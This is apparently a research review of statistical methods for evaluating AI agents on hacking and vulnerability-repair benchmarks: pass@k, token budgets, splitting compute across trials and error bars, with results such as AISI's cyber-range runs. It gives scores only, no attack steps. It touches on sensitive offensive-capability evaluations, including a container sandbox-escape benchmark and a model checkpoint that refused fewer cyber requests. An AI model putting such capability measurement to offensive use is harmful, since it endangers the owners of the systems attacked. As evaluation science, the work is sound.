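The curves for NYU CTF and AutoPenBench become so flat that it is a little surprising, since the InterCode CTF curve was still rising at ten trials. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues allowed single-agent baselines only 30 steps per trial.

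### Repairing vulnerabilities with current models

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents, running much newer models, on defence instead of attack. Each of its 250 tasks is an open-source code repository into which the researchers inserted vulnerabilities. The tasks cover 185 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. The agent gets the code and a description of the threats the software faces, but no hint of what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. It has one hour to repair them. A repair succeeds if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the software still passes its functionality tests. The researchers published 100 of the tasks and kept 150 private so that their solutions can't end up in training data.

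Each agent made four independent attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, with a pass@1 of 67.1% and a pass@4 of 79.2%. If every task had the same success rate of 67.1%, four independent trials would solve 1 − 0.329⁴, or 98.8%, nearly 20 points more than the agent managed. The breakdown by task shows where the difference comes from:

| Tasks out of 250 | Passed all four trials | Passed one to three | Passed none |
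|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if every task had p = 67.1% | 51 | 196 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 |

Opus 5.5 failed 329 of its 1,000 trials, and 208 of those failures were on the 52 tasks it never solved. Extra trials could only help with the other 121, which were on the 66 tasks it solved in some trials but not others.

The shortfall shows that failures are concentrated in certain tasks, but not the reason for it. Each trial ran in its own isolated container, so one trial is unlikely to have spoiled the next. The obvious explanation is that the tasks differ, though not necessarily in difficulty. When a model provider's safety filter blocked a request, the trial counted as a failure, so a task that always triggers the filter looks the same in the data as one the agent cannot do. The agent may also be able to solve some of the 52 tasks, since four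 failures in a row are likely even at a success rate of 10%. Twenty tasks went unsolved in 44 trials per task across all eleven agents, although every task has a reference repair that passes.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also fitted a model in which an agent's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. They estimated from it that Opus 5.5 would succeed less than half the time on 66 tasks (uncertainty range 48 to 78). The model assumes that the same tasks are hard for all agents, which is only roughly true. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did.

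The gain from running four trials instead of one ranged from 8.6 points for GPT-6 Astra to 21.6 points for GLM 5.3, which scored 42.0% with one trial. Weaker agents have more room to improve, so a more informative measure is the share of tasks unsolved after one trial that the next three trials solved. This share was between 32% and 38% for nine of the eleven agents, 27% for Mistral Large 4 and 24% for GPT-6 Astra. It was also 38% for the old Qwen model on InterCode CTF, although that model is far weaker and the tasks are very different. But the pattern isn't general, because the averages in Fan and colleagues' experiments ranged from 2% on the zero-day tasks to 17% on AutoPenBench.

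Running different agents may help more than repeating one. Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for Opus 5.5 alone, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest building systems that combine agents. However, the three agents had twelve trials per task between them and Opus 5.5 alone had only four, so a fair comparison would give Opus 5.5 twelve as well.

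To benefit from pass@4 in practice, a software maintainer would need something like the benchmark's hidden tests to pick out a correct repair.

### Agents that learn between trials

Wei and colleagues also tested a method in which the model read the record of each failed trial and wrote advice to include in the next trial's prompt. With this method, the agent solved 77.8% of the InterCode test tasks within five trials and 81.4% within ten, compared with 75.4% and 80.6% for independent trials.

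The advantage is small, and it is hard to tell how much of it is real. Both methods should score the same on the first trial, before any advice is given, but the method that uses advice scored 55.0% and the one without it scored 58.1%. That difference is larger than the later lead. But the method that uses advice started lower and still finished higher, cutting the number of unsolved tasks by 58.6%, compared with 53.6% for the other method.

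Fan and colleagues found a much larger advantage with a more elaborate system, CyberEvolver, which diagnoses each failed run and then rewrites parts of the agent, such as its instructions and its library of skills. It develops several versions at once and drops the less promising ones. With at most 16 runs per task, it scored 13.6 points higher on average than 16 independent trials of the original agent. It scored higher in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark setting, by 5.0 to 39.3 points. The flat curves above therefore show the limit of one agent design, not of the underlying models. The comparison somewhat favors CyberEvolver because the 16 runs don't include the extra model calls for diagnosing and rewriting.

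Learning from failure doesn't always help either. Fan and colleagues adapted another method, ACE, which refines a written playbook after each attempt. It scored lower than 16 independent trials in 10 of the 16 combinations and higher in three. The paper describes the ACE results as pass@4 in one place and as matched to the 16-run budget in another, so ACE may have had fewer than 16 attempts.

Training a model on its own successful runs can make extra trials less useful. Wei and colleagues collected 33 of the Qwen model's successful runs on the InterCode development tasks and trained the model on them. After ten passes over this data, its pass@1 on the development tasks was higher, but its pass@k at larger k was lower on both the development and the test tasks. Its attempts had become less varied, so it was more likely to fail again on a task it had failed once. The average number of tasks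 on which it got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.9 to 1.8.

Wei and colleagues report that five training passes worked better, with higher scores than the original model's on the test tasks at various values of k. But their failure counts raise some doubt about this at k = 1, because the model left an average of 16.8 tasks unsolved in a single trial after five passes, compared with 16.2 before training.

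### The measured gains

Evaluators of exploit development, where an agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack, have mostly published scores for only one number of trials per task. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on three such benchmarks. On ExploitBench, it reached the highest level of success on 21 of 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities. This is effectively a best-of-six score, since it combines three trials on each of two versions of the test. On SCONE-bench, which measures simulated theft from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), they report the best of eight trials. For ExploitGym, they give a two-hour time limit but not the number of trials. None of these results has a matching single-trial score, so they don't show how much the extra trials raised the scores.

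The table lists multi-trial scores that have a single-trial score for comparison. The rows from Fan and colleagues and from CWE-bench include both large and small gains.

| Benchmark | Model | Year | k | pass@1 | pass@k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF (36 tasks) | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 2025 | 10 | 58.1% | 80.6% | Wei and colleagues |
| NYU CTF | Qwen3-14B, untrained | 2025 | 2 | 2.0% | 3.0% | Zhuo and colleagues |
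| NYU CTF | Qwen3-14B, trained | 2025 | 2 | 7.7% | 9.6% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| NYU CTF | Kimi-K2.5 | 2026 | 16 | 30.4% | 39.6% | Fan and colleagues |
| AutoPenBench | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2026 | 16 | 34.4% | 51.5% | Fan and colleagues |
| CVE-Bench v2.1, zero-day | Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 16 | 14.7% | 15.0% | Fan and colleagues |
| CVE-Bench v2.1, one-day | MiniMax-M2.5 | 2026 | 16 | 15.8% | 30.0% | Fan and colleagues |
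| CWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| CWE-bench | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 4 | 64.2% | 72.8% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| CWE-bench | GLM 5.3 | 2026 | 4 | 42.0% | 63.6% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |

The highest k in these experiments is 16. Wei and colleagues list one evaluation that used more, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30 trials per task, and they estimate that their own budget of 8 GPU-hours would allow up to 33 trials. Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiments used up to 10,000. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each trial will usually fail all 16, so the cyber curves give almost no indication of how many of the unsolved tasks an agent would solve with hundreds of trials.

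## Is compute better spent on more trials or on one longer trial?

An evaluator with B tokens for a task can use them all on one trial or run k trials of B/k tokens each. One long trial is better when the agent would need more than B/k tokens to finish the task. Several shorter trials are better when agents tend to commit early to a wrong approach. Either option can be better for hacking tasks, and the most detailed comparison of the two did not include such tasks.

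The token budgets in these experiments look very large because they count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads its context at every step. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context uses 50 million tokens in about 500 steps.

### How a shorter limit changes the success rate

Let p(t) be the probability that a trial on a given task succeeds within t tokens. With a total budget of B tokens, one long trial succeeds with probability p(B), and at least one of k independent trials of B/k tokens each succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k.

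Suppose the budget is 50 million tokens. If a trial of 5 million tokens succeeds 10% of the time, ten of them give a 65.1% chance of at least one success, so a single 50-million-token trial is better only if its chance of success is higher than that. If the task can't be finished in 5 million tokens, the success rate at that length is zero, and even a thousand such trials would all fail.

The best choice can also lie between the extremes. Take an invented task that requires exactly 10 million tokens of work, on which half of all trials go down a dead end at the start and never recover:

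| Trials | Tokens per trial | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 50.0% |
| 2 | 25 million | 75.0% |
| 5 | 10 million | 96.9% |
| 10 | 5 million | 0% |

If an unfinished trial had the same chance of success in every additional million tokens, however long it had already run, splitting a token budget across several trials would work as well as spending it on one. Several trials are better when that chance falls as a trial goes on, and one longer trial is better when the agent has to do a lot of groundwork before it has any chance of success.

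### Longer trials on hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per trial at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They tested models released by the end of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that older models had usually stopped improving early, while recent ones benefited from limits 10 to 50 times higher than evaluators typically set.

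On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token limit per trial added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The average trial at AISI cost around $10, and every trial cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI cautions that it ran too few trials to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the scaffold, which condensed the agent's earlier history so that long trials could continue.

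McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, published more detailed curves in June 2026. Their report covers up to 12 models per benchmark, with five trials per task under each set of conditions. Ten of the models attempted 71 CTF tasks, with each trial capped at 50 million tokens. At $10 a trial, five trials per task would cost about $3,550 per model. The cyber results came from AISI's earlier evaluations, including the work with Irregular, so they do not independently confirm the March findings.

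The report plots a cumulative success curve for each model. For every successful trial, the researchers note how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = trials that succeeded within t tokens / all trials

Suppose three of five trials succeed, after 3, 8 and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The curve is then at 20% at 5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. Each point is the pass@1 that an evaluator would have measured with that token limit, so a single set of long trials also gives the scores for all lower limits. This assumes that agents would work the same way if they knew the limit was lower.

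All ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks at the 50-million-token cap, but the threshold for "still improving" was low. McFadyen and colleagues set it at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling, which is 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. With 355 trials per model, two successes in that range are enough to meet it. Agents solved 8% of tasks only above 10 million tokens, which is better evidence that long trials matter.

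### Long tasks need long trials

For each task that at least one agent had solved, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time the task would take a skilled human. The data cover 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The relation is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^c, with c between about 0.7 and 1.0

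A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Taken literally, this is much steeper than the fitted law. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with c = 1.0 the number of tokens should grow 60-fold, not a thousandfold as in the rule of thumb.

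The comparison uses the success that took the fewest tokens on each task, so it roughly shows the token limit below which p is zero. The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. This suggests that an agent with 50 million tokens has some chance of finishing the range in one trial but practically none in two trials of 25 million. Splitting the same total into twenty trials of 2.5 million, the limit AISI used in earlier research, would make success even less likely.

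Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the strongest models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The time horizon is the human completion time of cyber tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The effect is large, but the longer trials had twenty times the compute, and we can't tell from this result how twenty trials at the old limit would have done. They might have done better on tasks short enough to fit within 2.5 million tokens.

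The time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how many tokens an agent needs for it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used on 500 software-repair tasks. This is compatible with AISI's trend. Only three of the 500 tasks would take a human more than four hours, which left little room for a long-range trend to show, and the study measured total token use, whereas AISI measured the fewest tokens used in a successful run. AISI also describes the variation around its trend as significant. An evaluator could use the power law to choose a limit for a group of day-long tasks, but it isn't reliable for any single one.

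### One deep trial against ten shallower ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trial with several shorter ones on their five non-cyber benchmarks, keeping the total token budget fixed. For a total budget of B tokens, they cut already recorded trials off at B/k tokens and used the draw-counting formula to estimate the chance that at least one of k trials succeeded. The table gives the average results for six models, with the total budget set at each benchmark's cap. The last column gives the total budget at which ten trials began to beat one.

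| Benchmark | Total budget | One trial | Ten trials | Gain in points | Ten trials ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
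| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |

Splitting compute across ten trials beat running one long trial only when each of the ten was long enough to make progress. With smaller budgets, the single long trial did better. About 22,000 tokens per trial were enough on Humanity's Last Exam, while SWE-Bench Pro required between 2.3 and 3 million.

The gain from splitting the budget was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved fewer problems with ten trials than with one, because a tenth of the budget was too little for some problems they could otherwise solve. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, though, so one problem makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten trials on TerminalBench. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and if the trend has continued, today's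 models gain even less from splitting.

The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam may be partly an artefact of early stopping. To avoid waste, McFadyen and colleagues stopped a trial if the agent gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. This rule ended 98% of the trials without feedback on that benchmark, and only 2% used up their tokens. The "deep" trial therefore usually stopped short of its budget, while ten trials gave the agent ten separate starts. An agent that keeps repeating itself might not have used the remaining tokens well, but the two approaches did not use the same number of tokens. TerminalBench is a fairer test, although the rule also ended about two thirds of its no-feedback trials.

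This comparison did not include the CTF tasks or The Last Ones, so we can't use the gains in the table, or the budgets at which splitting began to help, as estimates for hacking tasks.

CTF tasks most resemble TerminalBench, since in both the agent runs commands in an environment that keeps its state between steps. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro also provide such an environment. On all three benchmarks, the gains from splitting were modest and appeared only near the cap. The large gains came on the two benchmarks where the agent only answers questions. Splitting probably needs a substantial minimum budget to help on CTF tasks too, as AISI's late successes also suggest.

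It is much harder to say how much splitting would gain or lose. Replacing one trial with two of half the length loses whatever the last doubling of the token limit had added. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a second trial would have to add more than 5.4 points to raise the success rate. In the experiments with smaller models, a second trial added 9.9 points for Wei and colleagues' agent on the easy InterCode tasks, but only 1.9 for Zhuo and colleagues' trained model on the harder NYU CTF. For a current model, either one long trial or two shorter ones could plausibly do better. AISI could probably settle the question for up to five trials without new runs, since it has five trials per CTF task and knows how many tokens each success took.

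### Three trials instead of one or ten

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares one long session with several shorter, separate ones on the same total budget. The main test was a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, where each solution gets a score instead of a pass or fail. The researchers gave the coding agent Kimi Code 100 million tokens, either in one session or divided equally among 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 independent sessions, and kept the best solution.

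Three sessions did best, leading one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At those margins, three sessions should produce the better solution about 82% of the time against one session and 89% of the time against ten. On a second benchmark, of machine-learning research tasks, an intermediate split again beat both extremes.

Liu and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the length of a session. If someone draws independent solutions and keeps the best, ten times as many draws have ten-to-one odds of containing the better solution, which corresponds to 400 Elo points. A session is therefore worth continuing while it improves by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. After that, the remaining tokens are better spent on new sessions. On the packing puzzle, the agent passed this point at 38 million tokens.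 They say that this predicts three sessions, but their formula rounds 100/38, or 2.6, down to two, so the rule was about right but not exact.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a long session slows down because the agent commits to an idea early and finds it harder to abandon as its memory fills with work based on that idea. More tokens then improve the chosen approach without making the agent reconsider it. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why a fresh start can help an agent that still has plenty of budget left.

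The rule would be harder to apply to a CTF task. A packing agent gets a new score with every solution, so an observer can watch its progress slow down. A CTF agent has no score until it finds the flag, so an evaluator would have to estimate p(t) from many trials of the task. The turning point also varied between tasks, and the average curve for a benchmark did not predict it well. A single limit for a set of tasks will probably be too short for some and too long for others.

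### Evidence from security tasks

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that on some CTF-style tasks, all successful trials used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that these tasks require a minimum amount of work. On others, the number of tokens used by successful trials varied widely, so several shorter trials might do better than one longer trial.

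*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) compared five ways of organising agents in 600 runs on 20 deliberately vulnerable targets. MAS-Indep, apparently several agents working independently, had the highest rate of confirmed findings, at 64.2%. SAS, apparently a single agent, had the lowest cost per confirmed finding, at $0.058. Because SAS had both a lower rate of findings and a lower cost per finding, its runs must have cost less, so the higher success rate of MAS-Indep may partly reflect higher spending.

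Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested whether longer trials help agents solve harder tasks. Their benchmark contains 132 real flaws in the rules that applications enforce, such as who may see or change what. In the main experiment, six agents attempted each task once with access to the source code and once without, with limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The researchers then raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 for ten tasks that every agent had failed, and added two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

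The model providers' safety filters blocked 21 of the 160 planned attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the other 139 succeeded. Three of these successes needed more time and money than the old limits allowed, so longer trials did help. The other five fell within the old limits, so a fresh attempt or a stronger model would have been enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not tested in the first round, accounted for four of the eight successes.

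The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the number of attempts, the limits and the set of models all changed together. Yang and colleagues also didn't try the obvious alternative of ten attempts at $5 each. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for the full hour and spent $27.62 on wrong ideas without finding the flaw. The same money would have paid for five new attempts at the original limit.

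## How many trials does a reliable estimate need?

About five trials per task are usually enough to estimate an agent's average success rate, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark contains. Claims about a single task need many more trials, and a direct estimate of pass@k needs at least k trials per task.

### Luck in the trials and luck in the tasks

A score can be wrong because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its trials, or because the benchmark's tasks are easier or harder than the wider class of hacking tasks they are supposed to represent. More trials reduce only the error from luck.

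Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, and the agent gets n trials on each. The per-task success rate p varies from task to task, with some variance v. The observed share of successes on a task also varies by chance around p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Averaging over T tasks divides the total by T:

variance of the score = (v + average of p(1 − p) / n) / T

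The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. The true average lies within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time.

For example, a benchmark of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, might have v = 0.10 and an average p(1 − p) of 0.11. Its pass@1 would then be 30%, because these two values always add up to pass@1 × (1 − pass@1).

| Trials per task | Standard error for all similar tasks | Standard error for these 40 tasks only |
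|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 5.0 points | 0 |

Going from one trial per task to five lowers the standard error by 1.7 points, but going from five to ten lowers it by only about 0.3 more, and no number of trials brings it below 5.0 points. The last column leaves out v and applies when the only question is how the agent does on these particular tasks, for example when checking whether a change to the scaffold helped. In that case, extra trials keep reducing the error.

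For a fixed total number of trials, adding tasks improves the estimate more than repeating each task more often. Four hundred trials give a standard error of 5.3 percentage points when spread over 40 tasks and 2.3 when spread over 400. However, the larger set requires writing 360 more tasks.

The variances in this example are invented but close to those of a real cyber benchmark. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports a pass@1 of 66.7% ± 15.9 points and a pass@5 of 90.5% ± 12.9 points on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. These figures match 95% intervals for 21 tasks with five trials each, which would imply a between-task variance of about 0.12 and an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11. With unlimited trials on the same 21 tasks, the margin on pass@1 would fall only from 15.9 points to about 14.5. AISI would need about four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

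An estimate can be uncertain even when every trial on a task has the same result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Repeating those tasks would add little, because the estimate is uncertain for two other reasons: there are only six of them, and none is long enough to show where the model starts to fail.

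AISI calculated its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. The software draws a random set of tasks from the suite, allowing repeats, then does the same with the runs for each of those tasks and recalculates the result. After 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results reflects chance variation in both the choice of tasks and the outcomes of the runs. Kassianik and colleagues also used bootstrap intervals for their Cybench scores. The method only resamples tasks already in the suite, so it can't correct for a suite that is too easy.

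### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores is more precise than the errors of the separate scores suggest, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the benchmark happens to be easy, both scores go up and the difference between them changes much less.

The evaluator takes the difference between the two models on each task and then averages these differences. The variance of the result is

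(variance of p₁ − p₂ + average of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n) / T

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates on a task. Suppose that both models have the variances in the 40-task example, and that their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. The variance of p₁ − p₂ is then 0.04, compared with 0.20 if each model had its own set of tasks.

| Trials per task | Standard error of the difference, separate task sets | Standard error of the difference, same tasks |
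|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 7.4 points | 3.9 points |

With ten trials per task, comparing two models task by task gives a 95% margin of 7.7 points, so a 10-point lead is clear. Each model's separate score has a margin of more than 10 points, so someone who looked only at those scores might conclude that the models were indistinguishable.

Testing models on the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise, and it helps much more with ten trials per task than with one. With a single trial, most of the error comes from chance variation between trials, which doesn't cancel out because it is independent for each model. Extra trials are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating one model's success rate. Outsiders can make this comparison only if evaluators publish the results for each task.

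### Five trials or ten

In a joint exercise, government AI institutes ran two open models (E and F) ten times on each task in Cybench and InterCode CTF. Seah and colleagues then looked at how the average success rate and its spread changed as they included more attempts.

The average fluctuated from one attempt to the next, and it fluctuated least for Model F on InterCode. The standard deviation generally fell as the number of attempts rose, more clearly on InterCode than on Cybench. Seah and colleagues concluded that uncertainty decreased over the first five attempts and then levelled off, and that running ten attempts gave no significant improvement over five.

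This is about what the formula predicts when luck in the choice of tasks counts as part of the error. The formula also fits the weaker effect of repetition on Cybench, where Model F failed most tasks nearly every time. In runs at temperature 1.0, Model F averaged 8.2% on Cybench, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across attempts. If that figure describes the spread between single-trial scores, the average p(1 − p) was only about 0.02 and the between-task variance about 0.055. The standard error would then be 4.3 points with one trial per task and 3.7 with unlimited trials, so repetition could hardly help.

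InterCode had much more variation within tasks, with some attempts succeeding and others failing on about half of them. Seah and colleagues therefore suggested pass@k for future exercises. This suggestion is in tension with the finding that five attempts are enough, because five attempts give a good estimate of the average success rate but no direct estimate of pass@10.

### A task the agent never solves

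Evaluators often want to say that a model can't do a particular task. If the agent fails n times out of n, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which such a run of failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about ten trials, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
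| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time. To show that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. At AISI's average of around $10 per trial, that would cost about $3,000 per task.

The bound applies to one task chosen in advance. If an agent fails all ten trials on each of 20 tasks, p is very unlikely to be as high as 26% on all of them, because an agent with that success rate would solve 19 of the 20 at least once on average.

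### Ten runs on The Last Ones

These limits matter most for cyber ranges, because each run is expensive and there are few ranges. AISI has two, which it says is too few to include in its estimates of task length. Most of its published completion counts for The Last Ones, the 32-step range, are out of ten attempts.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

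If an older checkpoint succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and a newer one in 6 of 10, the exact 95% intervals for their success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, which overlap widely. If the two had the same success rate, nine successes in the twenty runs would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. It completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the newer version, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April, was much stronger than the early one.

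The record for GPT-5.5 is more confusing because sources give three different counts. OpenAI reported in its system card, dated 23 April, that the model completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI published its own evaluation a week later, and both Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and Digital Watch, in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, reported its count as 2 of 10. AISI gave the count as 3 of 10 in its May post.

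| Model | Reported | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Axios, Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |

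AISI's May post explains the change for Mythos Preview but not the one for GPT-5.5. AISI most likely ran the range again, possibly with a different version of the model. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. GPT-5.5's pass@1 on the expert-level tasks also rose, from 66.7% in the system card to 71.4% in AISI's report, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 52.4%. A change in the tasks or the grading would probably have affected both models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also describes AISI's May chart as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but AISI's text says only GPT-5.5, so this isn't conclusive.

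The same version of the model could produce all three counts. A model that completes the range 20% of the time would score 1, 2 or 3 out of 10 in about 77% of ten-run batches, so the sequence is not a reliable sign of improvement. Adding the counts up to 6 out of 30 would also be wrong, since the batches may share runs or come from different checkpoints.

The same caution applies to the models that had not completed the range when Mythos Preview did. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs each with up to 100 million tokens, so their success rates could be as high as 26%. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had only five runs each with that token limit, so their success rates could be as high as 45%. They also had 10 or 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens, but no model that AISI tested has completed the range with so few tokens.

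Counting the steps completed gives more information per run than recording only whether the agent finished them all. Mythos Preview's early checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. But ten runs of 32 steps don't give 320 independent observations, because an agent that gets stuck early also misses all the later steps. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused data from the range with five runs per model, scored progress by nine milestones, which have the same problem.

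AISI's charts of progress on the range shade the area between the lowest and highest result at each token budget. More runs can only widen this band or leave it unchanged. Readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval, which usually narrows with more runs.

### Why pass@k is noisy when k is close to n

The draw-counting formula for pass@k works only when k is no larger than n, the number of trials run per task, so we can't estimate pass@100 directly from ten trials per task.

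Running exactly k trials is enough to get an estimate, but often a poor one. Kazdan and colleagues work out the variance of the estimate for a single task at the two extremes:

- at k = 1, it is p(1 − p)/n
- at k = n, it is (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ

For a task with p = 10% and ten trials, the standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points for pass@1 and 47.7 for pass@10. The true pass@10 is 65%, but the estimate can only be 0% or 100%, because there is one way to choose ten trials from ten. With 20 trials, the estimate averages over many ways to choose ten, and the standard deviation of pass@10 falls to 29.3 points. Scoring two separate batches of ten and averaging them would give a higher standard deviation of 33.7 points.

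These errors partly average out across a whole benchmark. The noise at k = n comes mainly from tasks where p is near 1/n, because the agent has a fair chance of solving them at least once in n trials and a fair chance of failing every time. Tasks that it is almost certain to solve at least once, or almost certain to fail every time, add very little noise. A benchmark with many hard but possible tasks therefore needs n well above k.

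### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of trials

To estimate pass@k for k larger than n, an evaluator has to assume something about how p varies across tasks. A common method skips this step and instead computes pass@k for every k up to n, plots the negative logarithm of pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it to larger k.

Kazdan and colleagues point out that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but pass@k estimates at different values of k are neither independent nor equally noisy. The estimates all come from the same trials, and for a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at every other k. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' method, which sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a distribution to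 the bins, did better but consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

Their own method fits the distribution of p directly to the counts of successes. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the probability of s successes in n trials on a task is

C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b)

This is called the beta-binomial distribution. The software finds the a and b that make the observed counts across all tasks most likely. The prediction for pass@k is then 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b), as before.

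An advantage of this approach is that it treats zero successes in ten trials as a likely result for any small p, not as proof that p is zero. It can also combine tasks with different numbers of trials.

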